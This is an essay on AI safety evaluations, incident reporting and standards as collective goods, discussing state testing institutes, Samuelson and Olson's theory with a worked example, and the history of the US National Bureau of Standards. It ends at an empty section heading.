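# The state's role in supplying collective goods for AI safety and legitimacy

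## Collective goods in AI safety, and who supplies them today

A collective good benefits a whole group, regardless of who paid for it. A lighthouse, for example, guides every passing ship, including those whose owners did not help pay for it. The three most important collective goods in AI safety are the capacity to evaluate AI models, incident reporting, and agreed standards, which together form a shared safety infrastructure. The companies that train advanced models (developers), their customers and the public all benefit from this infrastructure, but each developer has an incentive to free-ride by letting others pay for it. Governments have supplied part of it, mostly since 2023. How much they should supply, and by what means, is disputed.

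Before an American developer releases a model, its own staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold. The company may also hire an outside firm or give the model to government testers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. Until autumn 2026, the testers' centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the abbreviation used here). NIST's official page under the new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the centre as industry's main contact in government for testing. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that these agreements let government evaluators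 examine models before public release and continue testing them afterwards. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the model can do when safeguards don't limit it.

All of this depends on the developer's consent. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with US car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars with dummies inside, publishes the data, and sets national safety standards.

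When a model fails after release, who hears about it depends on the country, and often on whether the company chooses to tell anyone. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, used public information to assess the arrangements of 24 countries. Its *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable mechanisms for reporting incidents and sharing near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). This method would underrate a country with a working but confidential channel, so the figure is better evidence about public arrangements than about private ones. In the United States, reporting arrangements are still unsettled. The White House has given a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, 120 days to make recommendations on AI, and its remit includes a review of how AI companies report breaches and hacks,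 according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

The remaining collective good is a standard for judging the model. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. They agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards, which are internal to the companies being audited.

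### Public goods, club goods and the rest

Economists sort goods into four kinds, based on whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. It is excludable if the supplier can keep out people who do not pay or do not belong. The general examples below come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues. The AI examples apply the same two criteria.

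| | Outsiders can be kept out | Outsiders cannot be kept out |
|---|---|---|
| **One person's use leaves less for others** | *Private good*: an oil reserve; a week of a skilled tester's time | *Common good*: fish in the ocean; published test questions, which lose their worth once models have trained on them |
| **One person's use leaves as much for others** | *Club good*: a satellite network; confidential test results | *Public good*: a stable climate; open-source test software |

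Collective goods are public goods and club goods, the bottom row of the table. "Public" describes who can benefit from a good, not who produces it. A charity can produce a public good, and a government that classifies its findings produces a club good.

Software for testing AI systems is the clearest public good in AI safety. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the government's science department with more than 100 technical staff, wrote Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. An additional user takes nothing away from existing users, and AISI could not easily exclude anyone now that the code is in circulation.

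Whether a test result is a public good or a club good depends largely on whether it is disclosed. Some of CAISI's work takes place in classified settings, and ABC News reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, which led members of Congress to ask why in August 2026. A result that reaches only the developer and a few agencies is a club good, and a hospital deciding whether to buy the model gets no benefit from it. Publishing the same result would make it a public good, like crash-test data.

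There are reasonable grounds for withholding some results. A detailed account of how a model helped with a cyberattack may also help an attacker. Blomquist and colleagues argue more broadly that safety measures are often closely tied to measures that make systems more capable, so competing states hesitate to share them. Published tests also become less reliable over time. If the questions end up in the next model's training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability.

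Incident information can also be a public good or a club good. A published finding about why a system failed is a public good, because every developer can learn from it without using it up. A finding shared only among members is a club good. A likely example appears in the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), which reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is trying to set up an AI-specific centre where it and private companies would exchange information on security threats. Similar centres in other industries generally send their more sensitive warnings only to members. An AI centre that did the same would protect its members but do much less for a small firm outside it.

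Standards also gain value as more people use them. If two institutes test two models with different methods, a reader cannot tell whether a gap between the scores comes from the models or the methods. A common method mostly rules out the second explanation, and each further institute that adopts it adds another set of comparable results. The text of a standard may still be excludable. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sells its standards, while NIST gives its guidance away.

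Evaluation capacity is the least clear example of a collective good. Blomquist and colleagues class computing power, research funding and specialised talent as rival and excludable, which makes them private goods, even though the knowledge they produce is often public. An evaluator who spends a fortnight on one model can't test another during that time. This is why Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who want AISI to take on new tasks, also warn against overstretching its technical staff. A government can share Inspect with the world at almost no cost, but each additional evaluation requires paid staff and computing power.

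### Require, pay, produce, license

Supplying a collective good can mean providing it, which is ensuring that it exists, or producing it, which is doing the work oneself. A state can provide a good without producing any of it, and it has four instruments to choose from.

The state can require developers to do safety work. The EU's AI Act, for example, obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them at their own expense.

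The state can use taxpayers' money to fund collective goods that people outside government supply. For example, the British government has an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe as support for innovative technologies in AI assurance, meaning checking AI systems and vouching for them.

The state can itself produce collective goods for AI safety. AISI's staff test models and write test software, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models.

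The state can also license, deciding who may do the work or whose work counts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the UK Accreditation Service certify assurance firms that meet requirements AISI would help write. Government departments could then buy from a list of certified firms, and private customers could treat the certificate as a mark of quality. The proposal would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit.

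Real schemes combine these instruments. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, mixes licensing with payment by proposing one body that would both accredit evaluators and fund them. Such combinations are often necessary because each instrument has a gap that another can fill. A state that requires evaluations needs someone who can tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one, which is hard if it has never produced any. A state that produces evaluations without requiring access, as Britain does, can test only what companies agree to hand over. Licensing establishes who is fit to audit a developer without determining who pays the auditor.

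The White House accord uses none of the four. The administration has asked companies to police themselves and, according to ABC News, has not said how it will monitor them.

### Two senses of legitimacy

Arguments for public supply often appeal to legitimacy as well as safety, but the word has two meanings that are easily confused. In the descriptive sense, an arrangement is legitimate if people accept it as rightful, which a survey can measure. In the normative sense, which a survey cannot settle, an arrangement is legitimate if it deserves that acceptance, for example because it is impartial or answers to the people it affects.

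The public's acceptance of a testing body can differ from the acceptance it deserves. A body might be widely trusted while quietly softening its findings, or honest and competent but almost unknown. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that somebody could now alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. If they are right, the centre deserves less acceptance than before, even if public opinion of it does not change. Others in the same debate think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which might raise its public standing without making it more independent.

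The literature on testing institutes does not always distinguish between being accepted and deserving acceptance. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists legitimacy, along with authority and resources, among the things that institutes gain from being part of government. This is plausible as a claim about how companies and foreign governments receive them. The paper also suggests that government status may have lowered the institutes' risk of capture compared with industry-led bodies. Capture means that a public body comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, so this second claim bears on whether the institutes deserve acceptance. The paper hedges it by counting their closeness to industry among the institute model's open problems.

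### The suppliers in late 2026

Six kinds of organisation now supply shared safety infrastructure.

| Supplier | What it does | Who funds it |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing institutes (AISI, CAISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute) | Test models or develop test methods; write guidance | National taxpayers |
| EU AI Office | Enforces EU rules on general-purpose models; evaluates them | The EU budget |
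| Private verifiers (METR, Apollo Research) | Evaluate or audit models and developers from outside government | Donations and grants, or fees from clients |
| Industry bodies (Frontier Model Forum) | Share threat information and safety practices among developers | Member companies |
| Incident databases (AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor) | Collect and sort public reports of harm | Donations and grants; governments, in the OECD's case |
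| Standards bodies (ISO; CEN and CENELEC in Europe) | Agree and publish written standards | Members' fees and sales of standards, with some public money |

The rows overlap. CAISI is part of NIST, a standards agency, and writes guidance as well as running tests. For example, NIST has announced key practices from CAISI for preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation.

The British, American and Japanese government institutes, all founded in 2023 and 2024, are similar despite their different names. Araujo and colleagues describe them as a "first wave". Each is a technical body inside government with a mandate specifically for the safety of advanced AI, while other departments handle the rest of AI policy. None has had regulatory powers. Their work centres on evaluations, which support research into making and keeping models safe, the development of standards, and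 cooperation with industry and other governments. Britain and the United States set out to develop new tests, while Japan planned to adopt tests developed elsewhere.

Araujo and colleagues argue that the institutes' lack of regulatory power was in some ways an advantage, because it kept them small, quick and out of the political fights that surround regulators. They also think companies probably opened their models to the institutes partly because they expected stronger enforcement if they refused. If so, voluntary access has depended on the threat of enforcement, and it should weaken wherever companies stop believing in that threat.

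The EU AI Office is also interested in evaluations, but as a regulator it can require what AISI and CAISI have to request.

The Federation of American Scientists says that safety claims for AI systems still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. "Entirely" goes too far, given the number of models that AISI and CAISI have tested, but the description is often close to the truth for outsiders such as customers and journalists, who cannot check a claim against unpublished results.

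The debate divides into four accounts of what the state should do about this, or why it acts as it does. On the market-failure account, markets supply too little of any collective good, and the state should make up the shortfall. On the market-building account, states create the markets they oversee, through the tests, standards and licences that buyers and sellers need to deal with one another. Functionalists explain public supply by its benefit to capitalism as a whole, which depends on things such as public trust that no firm can secure alone. Defenders of private supply expect verifiers, insurers and industry clubs to supply most of these goods, and want the state to let them.

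## The case for public supply because markets supply too little

Defenders of the market-failure account argue that an AI company spending its own money for its own benefit will spend far less on shared tests, incident reports and standards than everyone else would want, even if it is neither careless nor greedy. The reasoning comes from the American economists Paul Samuelson and Mancur Olson, who wrote about public spending, unions and farm lobbies decades before large AI models existed.

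Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" (1954) drew strong criticism but led to a large body of research, according to *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (2009). Samuelson asked how much of a collective good a society should buy. With a private good, such as a week of a tester's time, a developer should keep buying until one more week is worth no more to it than the price. With a collective good, such as a published test method, an extra £1m spent on improvements helps every developer that runs the test and every customer who reads the results, so the cost should be compared with the sum of all their benefits.

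Samuelson's condition for efficient supply follows from this. Spending should continue until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits (what each person gains from the next unit) equals the marginal cost (what that unit costs). Before that point, spending another £1m is worth more than £1m to the people who benefit, combined.

The right amount of a collective good is much harder to find than to describe. A shopkeeper learns what customers want because people who don't pay go without. Hammond explains in *The Economist as Social Physician* that people can hide what a collective good is worth to them and hope that others will pay. If a government billed developers according to how much they said they valued shared tests, each would have a reason to understate that value. If it charged them nothing, each would have a reason to exaggerate.

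### Why groups fall short of their common interest

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, challenged an assumption he found throughout the social sciences, that people who share an interest will act together to advance it. His dictionary entry *collective action* (Olson, 2008) restates the theory with the example of farmers who would all gain from an import tariff. Each farmer would get the higher price whether or not he paid dues to the organisation lobbying for the tariff, and his dues alone are very unlikely to determine whether it passes. So he doesn't pay, and if every farmer reasons this way, nobody lobbies for the tariff they all want.

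Olson argued that large groups escape this trap only through coercion, such as taxes, or through what he called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether the individual has contributed. A professional association uses such a reward when it gives its journal and insurance only to paying members.

Small groups are less predictable, because one member may gain enough from the good to pay for it alone. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". His test is whether the member's share of the group's gain is larger than the cost divided by the group's total gain. A company that receives a fifth of the benefit will pay the full cost if the group's benefit is more than five times that cost. But it will buy only the amount that suits it best. The other members receive that amount free and add nothing, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by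 the small, though he said he meant no moral judgement.

Besides privileged groups, Olson described "intermediate" and "latent" ones. In an intermediate group, no member would provide the good alone, but the group is small enough for members to notice who isn't contributing, so they may or may not reach a bargain to provide it together. A latent group has so many members that no one notices whether any other member contributes. The leading AI developers are few enough to be a privileged or intermediate group, while the public is a latent group.

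### A worked example

In this invented example, five developers can all use the results of a shared testing programme. Let G be the total spent on it in a year, in millions of pounds. Each developer gains 2√G, and the public gains 10√G from safer products and fewer accidents. Because of the square root, each further pound brings less than the one before. A developer gains £2m when total spending is £1m, £4m when it is £4m, and £6m when it is £9m.

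A developer deciding alone gains £2m from the first £1m it spends, so the spending pays even if nobody else contributes. A second £1m would raise its gain to only about £2.83m, an extra £0.83m for £1m spent, so it stops there. Formally, its marginal benefit is 1/√G, which equals the marginal cost of 1 when G = 1. The other four developers face the same returns, so once one has spent £1m, none of them has a reason to add more. The group is privileged by Olson's rule because each developer receives a fifth of the group's £10m gain, while the cost is only a tenth of it. The developer that pays ends up £1m ahead and each of the four free-riders ends up £2m ahead, so each would prefer that another developer paid.

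Now suppose the five form a club and decide jointly. Their joint gain is 10√G and their joint marginal benefit is 5/√G, which equals 1 when G = 25. If they split the cost equally, each pays £5m and gains £10m.

Samuelson's condition also counts the public's benefit. The total gain is now 20√G, the summed marginal benefit is 10/√G, and the efficient level is G = 100. At that level, a further £1m would bring each developer about £0.1m and the public about £0.5m, for a total of £1m across all the developers and the public.

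| Who decides | Spending (£m) | Developers' gain | Public's gain | Developers' gain minus cost | Everyone's gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer alone | 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| A club of the five | 25 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Everyone affected | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The club stops at £25m rather than £100m because it counts only its own members' benefits. When spending stands at £25m, another £1m is worth about £1m to the developers and about £1m to the public. Raising spending to £100m would cost another £75m but bring the developers only £50m, so they would lose £25m by paying for it themselves. Better cooperation among the five wouldn't help, because they are already cooperating perfectly. The public would gain £50m and could in principle make up the difference, but it consists of millions of people with a few pence or pounds at stake each, and Olson expected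 such groups to do nothing. A government can fund the extra spending by taxing the public, the developers, or both.

The same table also shows that a club can achieve most of the improvement without public supply. Moving from uncoordinated spending to a club raises total net gain by £56m, and moving from the club to the efficient level adds only £25m. The club's share is smaller when the public has more at stake. If the public's gain were 40√G instead of 10√G, the efficient level would rise to £625m, and the club, still choosing £25m, would capture only 36% of the possible net gain. The case for public supply therefore depends heavily on the benefit to people outside the club, which is also the hardest number to measure.

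Real developers might not reach even the club's level. In 1965 Olson expected that small groups acting voluntarily would usually supply less than was best for the group. He was more hopeful in the later dictionary entry, writing that two large firms have an incentive to keep bargaining until they reach the best joint result.

### Tests, incident reports and standards

The argument doesn't fit all three parts of the shared safety infrastructure equally well.

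The case for public supply of evaluations is strongest for test methods and published findings, and weaker for the testers' hours, which are a private good. Samuelson's early critics, among them the economist Stephen Enke, pointed out that roads, hospitals and police protection get worse as more people use them, and so don't match his definition of a collective good. Samuelson replied, as Hammond recounts, that his model was an extreme case and that most government activities were a blend of public and private goods. He also suspected that any government function with no trace of a public good deserved careful scrutiny. A government testing institute would barely meet that standard if it looked for bugs in a company's product and told only that company, but would easily meet it if it worked out how to measure whether models help people break into computer networks.

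A developer has a commercial reason to test whether its model gives customers wrong answers. It has a much weaker reason to test for harm to third parties, such as a hospital that a criminal attacks with the model's help, because they don't decide whether to renew the subscription.

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) recommended more collaboration in red teaming, in which skilled people attack a system to find its flaws. They argued that pooling the work would spread its cost and give smaller companies access to better testing than they could otherwise afford. They also recognized that collaboration is difficult because the companies with the most to learn from each other are in fierce competition and so have the most secrets to protect.

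Incident reports have a worse problem, which Brundage and colleagues described early on. The organisation that discloses an incident suffers harms such as bad publicity, while everyone who learns from it benefits. They argued that developers by default have an incentive to report mainly good news, which leaves regulators, users and the public with a skewed picture of the risks.

In an invented example, a developer discovers that its model has been leaking customers' files. Publishing the details would cost it £3m in lost sales, but would let four rivals avoid losses of £1m each and save the public £5m. Disclosure would therefore be worth £9m to others, but the developer would receive none of it. In the testing example, one company had reason to spend the first £1m alone, but here the developer's best choice is to publish nothing. Part of the £3m isn't a loss to society, because some of the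 departing customers will buy from rivals instead. Those extra sales increase the benefit to others and make disclosure even less attractive to the developer.

Brundage and colleagues proposed making it less risky to speak up rather than offering money, which isn't the obvious remedy here. A neutral third party, bound by a non-disclosure agreement, would collect reports and remove the names. The anonymized reports would go into a secure database, and researchers would look for patterns in them. Brundage and colleagues expected developers to start this among themselves, and thought the lessons could inform any later government effort to require or reward reporting.

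Free-riding on standards depends on what the standard requires. Somebody has to pay the engineers who draft it, and every company would prefer to send fewer of its own. Once a common way of measuring something exists, though, most developers have a reason to adopt it, because it lets them be compared with others. If a standard requires expensive safeguards, each developer may want its rivals to follow it while hoping to avoid the expense itself. One of Brundage and colleagues' opening questions was how a developer could verify that its competitors would follow best practice and not cut corners. Without a way to verify this, a careful company risks losing business to a less careful one.

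### From companies to countries

Blomquist and colleagues, whose 2025 paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative supplied the fourfold classification of goods above, treat AI safety as a global public good. They argue that markets may supply too little of it because a company pays the full cost of its safety measures but can't capture all the benefits. Governments and research institutions can also free-ride, because each benefits from the protection that others' efforts provide. A government may hesitate to spend heavily on safety if it fears that a rival will put the same resources into offensive capabilities.

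Even so, one state's supply can benefit others. Blomquist and colleagues use Olson's idea of the privileged group to suggest that a powerful state may gain enough from safety to pay for it whatever other states do. It might, for example, set and enforce standards mainly in its own interest, and other countries would still benefit. Britain's release of Inspect, its free testing software, has already worked this way on a small scale. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that great powers acting separately may provoke one another into racing, which could undo some of the benefit.

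How far one state can get alone depends on how individual efforts combine. The paper distinguishes three patterns. Some goods need only a single best shot. If one laboratory finds a better way to prove that software is safe, everyone can use it. Other goods depend on the weakest link, as when dangerous development in one country exposes all the rest, however careful they are. A third group, including agreed assessment standards, builds up from many contributions. The worked example is of this type, since it adds every pound to a single total. A rich government can supply a best shot for the world, but it cannot fix a weak link in another country through its own spending.

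Blomquist and colleagues don't recommend particular policies, and they acknowledge three difficulties with their framing. Calling safety everyone's responsibility may make the few companies and states that control advanced AI less accountable. Sharing safety research is risky because it is entangled with capability research. And safety requirements may hold back poorer countries that hope to use AI for development. Those countries had a similar fear in climate negotiations, that limits on emissions would hamper their industries.

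### Safety work that also makes models more capable

The entanglement of safety with capabilities complicates the economics as well as the diplomacy. If a technique makes a model both safer and more useful, developers can profit from its usefulness and don't need a subsidy to develop it. The market may therefore already supply enough of the technique, and public money spent on it may speed up the capabilities that worry people.

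Blomquist and colleagues try to sort safety work by whether it can be separated from capability research. They consider testing protocols, incident response procedures, documentation standards and shutdown mechanisms clearly separable. They think technical alignment research (work on making systems pursue the goals their developers intend), reliability improvements, and evaluations that themselves require sophisticated AI reasoning remain tightly coupled to capability research. By this sorting, most of the shared safety infrastructure is separable, which helps the case for funding it publicly.

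However, the boundary between safety and capability work isn't firm. The paper first uses interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, as an example of entanglement, because it could improve oversight but also enable riskier applications. It later lists interpretability tools among the work that people can credibly separate from capabilities. Funders who relied on such a list would still have to judge each project, and applicants would have a strong incentive to describe capability work as safety work, which the paper calls "safety-washing".

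### Safety as a selling point

Many companies would object that safety attracts customers. A model that leaks data or invents legal cases loses them, and a developer with a good safety record can charge more. Brundage and colleagues themselves saw evidence about safety as a way for developers to earn trust. They thought that just knowing a company had a red team could make it seem more trustworthy, if the team was effective and could be shown to be at work.

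Nearly all of this is consistent with the market-failure account. In the worked example, each developer already gains from testing, which is why spending isn't zero. A good reputation is also a selective incentive in Olson's sense, since it goes to the company that did the work. Econlib stresses that Olson claimed only that organisers of collective action need some way to make contributing worthwhile, not that collective action must fail. It also describes his "by-product theory", in which a group sells its members something they want and pays for lobbying out of the profits. Shared safety knowledge could similarly be a by-product of companies making their own products dependable.

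Reputation rewards a company for its own visible efforts, so it encourages the company to test its own model and advertise the result. It gives the company much less reason to work on a method that rivals can use equally well, and it discourages candor about failures. Buyers also reward only what they can judge, so if they can't tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one, a company can earn much of the same goodwill with the cheaper version.

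### From underprovision to government

Even if the market supplies too little testing, it doesn't follow that civil servants should do it. Davis and Whinston (1967) made this point about Samuelson's theory in *On the Distinction between Public and Private Goods*. They wrote that, despite the title of his paper, his model is one of market failure and is not directly concerned with public expenditure. The model identifies a shortfall but doesn't establish whether a government should fill it by producing the good, buying it from others, or requiring developers to supply it.

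In the worked example, any of these instruments could in principle raise spending from £25m to £100m. Brundage and colleagues discussed a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the safety outcomes it wants and private organisations compete to design and carry out the oversight. They saw private auditing as a complement to government regulation, not a replacement for it. The argument for direct production has to rest on other grounds, such as the need for secret information or the difficulty of buying good evaluations without in-house expertise.

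Public money can also displace private money. The five developers, acting separately, want a total of only £1m, so if a government contributed £0.5m, they would cut their own spending by the same amount and the total would stay at £1m. Only public spending above £1m would raise the total. Blomquist and colleagues worry that if governments declare safety research a public good and expect companies to share it, companies may do less of it.

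Governments have their own failures, and the theory predicts some of them. In his 1955 follow-up, Samuelson wrote of the "fatal inability of any decentralized market or voting mechanism" to find the efficient level, so elections don't solve the problem either. A minister choosing a testing budget doesn't know that the public's gain is 10√G. Developers know more, but they have reasons to slant what they tell her.

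Olson's theory implies that the free-riding that justifies a public institute also exposes it to capture. Five companies with tens of millions at stake will find it fairly easy to organise and lobby over what the institute tests and publishes. The public will not find it easy, because each person has very little at stake, even though the total is larger. Olson noted in his dictionary entry that no major country has most of its consumers in an organisation that works mainly for consumers, and concluded that collective action tends to favour established interests.

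The worked example gives a rough idea of how much money a state can waste before public supply loses its advantage. Suppose a state spends the full £100m, but only part of it produces useful tests. The result is still better than that of five developers acting separately unless the state wastes about 65% of the money. It is better than that of a well-run club only if the state wastes less than about 23%.

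## The case that states build the markets they oversee

The worked example assumed that five developers could already buy a test at a known cost, and that everyone knew what more testing was worth. Defenders of the market-building account ask who first decides what counts as a test, who may sell one, and what a buyer can do if the result is wrong. They usually answer that the state does, so they reject the idea that markets come first and governments step in later.

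The economic historian Karl Polanyi made this argument about nineteenth-century England in *The Great Transformation* (1944). In 1834, for example, Parliament ended poor-relief payments that had topped up low wages, which pushed many more people into the labour market. "Laissez-faire itself was enforced by the state", Polanyi wrote (quoted by his critic Hodgson in *The Muddled Mystique of Karl Polanyi*). He thought free markets also made more work for administrators, who had to watch the markets constantly to keep them free. Meanwhile, other groups pressed for laws to protect people and nature from the market. Polanyi called these opposing pressures the "double movement".

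In *Markets as Politics*, the sociologist Neil Fligstein (1996) names four institutions that firms need to compete and trade stably. Suppose a hospital wants to hire a firm to audit an AI diagnostic tool. Property rights settle who has a claim on the audit firm's profits, so investors know what they are buying. Governance structures are the rules on competition and cooperation, such as antitrust law, which affect whether rival auditors may pool their methods. Rules of exchange cover who can deal with whom and on what terms, including whether the hospital can enforce its contract after a careless audit. Conceptions of control are the firms' shared understandings of how their market works, such as whether an audit is a single inspection or a service that lasts for years. Firms largely develop these understandings themselves, but Fligstein thinks the state must at least tolerate them.

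He also insists that market laws are never neutral, because they favour some firms over others. If a government required every AI auditor to hold an expensive certificate, a large accounting firm could bear the cost more easily than a three-person start-up.

The political scientist Steven Vogel calls the design of such rules "marketcraft" and compares its importance to that of statecraft. Vogel (2018) argues that freeing a market usually takes more regulation. Established telephone companies were unlikely to give up their market power voluntarily, so governments created competition by making them lease their lines to rivals. In *The Marketcraft Solution*, Vogel argues that it is misleading to call a financial disclosure rule an intervention, because it enables the stock market by helping investors make better decisions.

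On the market-failure account, the state makes up a shortfall, such as the £75m of testing that the club of developers left unfunded. The state's role on the market-building account is to supply what trade depends on, such as a definition of the service, a way to judge sellers and a remedy for bad work. Even if a government paid for all £100m of testing, the hospital might still be unable to tell which of two audit firms was competent.

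Samuelson's theory of public goods largely covers courts and common measures, which can themselves be seen as public goods. But his condition for efficient supply takes as given who the people are and what each of them gains, and market rules help determine both. An antitrust ruling can change the number of developers, and a liability rule can change how much each one gains from testing.

### The National Bureau of Standards

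The founding of the US National Bureau of Standards in 1901 is a useful test of the theory because the United States already had large markets but very poor measurement. In *Measures for Progress*, the Bureau's official history, Cochrane (1966) chose to tell the story from the founders' point of view, and much of his evidence comes from people who campaigned for the Bureau.

William Mason, who taught at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, complained in 1892 about eight "authoritative" values for the US gallon, and used a ninth that he had worked out himself. In Brooklyn, surveyors recognised four different legal feet, and some strips of land escaped tax because they did not legally exist after two surveys in different units. Builders had to order 15 to 20% more material than they needed because its quality was so uneven.

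Private firms had tried to fill the gap. Independent agencies tested goods for industry, but their standards were subjective. Electric light companies agreed to rate a certain lamp at 2,000 candlepower, although it gave only 400 to 500 by British or German standards. American makers of electrical instruments regularly sent their products to Germany for recalibration because customers did not know or did not accept the makers' own standards.

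The campaign for a national laboratory began inside the government. Lyman Gage, the Treasury Secretary and a former Chicago banker, brought in the physicist Samuel Stratton, who drafted the bill. Scientific societies, railways, steel companies and electrical manufacturers endorsed it. They worried about foreign competition and confusion at home. Germany's instrument and optical glass makers had tripled their exports in a decade and openly credited their national laboratory, and Britain had set up its National Physical Laboratory in 1899. Joseph Cannon, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, thought no such bureau should exist, but Congress passed the bill in March 1901.

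The Bureau kept the national standards, compared other people's standards with them, calibrated instruments and measured the properties of materials. Governments used its services free of charge, while companies and universities paid a fee. The bill's sponsor had promised that fees would largely repay the cost, but the Bureau never became self-supporting. It also could not enforce the standards, because Congress left that to the states.

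The Bureau's work soon went beyond weights and lengths. It prepared hundreds of standard samples of materials, which helped factories control the quality of their products, according to NIST's *The Founding*. In 1904 a fire destroyed more than 1,500 buildings in Baltimore, and few of the hoses brought by fire crews from other cities fitted the hydrants. The Bureau, which had collected more than 600 sizes and variations of hose coupling, then helped choose a national standard. In 1905 one of its officials invited state inspectors to a meeting about weights and measures. Only eleven people came, but they agreed to meet every year and work towards uniform laws, according to NIST.

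This history supports a weaker claim than Polanyi's. The electrical industry had attracted $200 million of investment by 1900, so a large market existed before adequate national standards did. But it worked badly. Lawsuits over measurements were frequent, and some lamps gave a fraction of their advertised light. At the request of private companies, the Bureau repaired and extended a market they had already built.

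### A British market for checking AI

Buyers in Britain's AI assurance market also struggle to judge what they are getting. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the market and estimates that they employ 12,500 people and contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Third-party firms, which check systems for other organisations, make up a relatively small part of the market.

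The government, which wants to promote the industry, projects that the market could be worth more than £18.8 billion a year by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption. That would take growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite the roadmap for a figure of nearly £20 billion by 2030, but the government's date is 2035.

The roadmap describes four barriers, of which quality is the closest to the problem of the eight gallons. Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) issues them, and buyers can't easily tell how good they are. Skills are scarce because the work needs people who understand machine learning, law and governance. Auditors often can't get the information they need, since clients fear exposing trade secrets or don't know what an auditor requires. Finally, firms have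 little commercial incentive to invest in new methods and few places to develop them together.

The government decided to start with the people who do assurance work. It planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, set out the skills assurance professionals need, and map the information auditors should receive. A scheme to certify or register individuals could follow, perhaps beginning with auditors. By June 2026 several bodies had taken on parts of this work, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads on professional standards. AISI and the National Physical Laboratory lead on measurement and innovation. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, leads the industry advisory group.

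The government also considered accrediting whole firms or certifying their methods, but judged that the market wasn't mature enough. It worried that certifying a method might suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. This is an important difference from 1901, because any length will do for a foot as long as everyone uses the same one, but a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon can be wrong even if every auditor in the country uses it. An official certificate would make such a mistake harder to correct.

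Money is a smaller part of the plan. The government planned to open the £11 million innovation fund for applications in spring 2026. The fund targets risks from highly capable AI and equals about 1% of what the industry added to the economy in 2024.

AISI's free software, Inspect, may do more to help new firms enter the market. To evaluate a model, a firm needs software that gives the model tasks, lets it use tools in a closed environment, records what it does and scores the results. A new firm that uses Inspect doesn't have to build or buy this software before selling its first evaluation, and can spend the money on designing better tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect Inspect to cut entry costs significantly if government support continues. They also expect British firms to benefit from a pool of workers who already know the software.

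Firms that use Inspect still have to pay for staff and computing power, and a new firm still needs a developer or customer to let it examine the model. If many firms use Inspect, a fault in its code could distort their results in the same way.

### Should the state set the direction?

The British plan aims to make assurance trustworthy and help the industry grow. The economist Mariana Mazzucato makes the stronger claim that states should also decide what a new market is for. In a 2024 article for Project Syndicate, she and Gernone argue that innovation always has a direction, which emerges from a struggle between companies, public bodies and universities. Large companies now mostly set the direction of AI, and Mazzucato and Gernone expect them to use that position to extract money from everyone else.

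They point to the internet, whose early designers, working partly through a US defence research agency, built a neutral network that anyone could use to create new services. They doubt that private companies would have chosen such an open design. For AI, they want governments to invest alongside companies and attach conditions to the money, such as greater openness, high labour standards and a share of the profits. A government that applied this advice to assurance might give grants only to firms that publish their test methods.

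Alberto Mingardi, a free-market critic, replied in 2015 to Mazzucato's earlier book, *The Entrepreneurial State*. He argued that she had drawn general advice from a small part of twentieth-century history and neglected nineteenth-century industrialisation, which happened without huge public spending on research. He added that even where a state did fund an important technology, it doesn't follow that states should direct the next one.

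Mazzucato and Gernone describe how the telephone company AT&T persuaded the Federal Communications Commission in 1955 to ban a device that reduced noise on telephone receivers. They present this as a warning about private monopoly, but it also complicates their argument, because a public regulator imposed the ban. Any government that can steer a market for the public can also steer it for an established company.

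### Promoting an industry while regulating it

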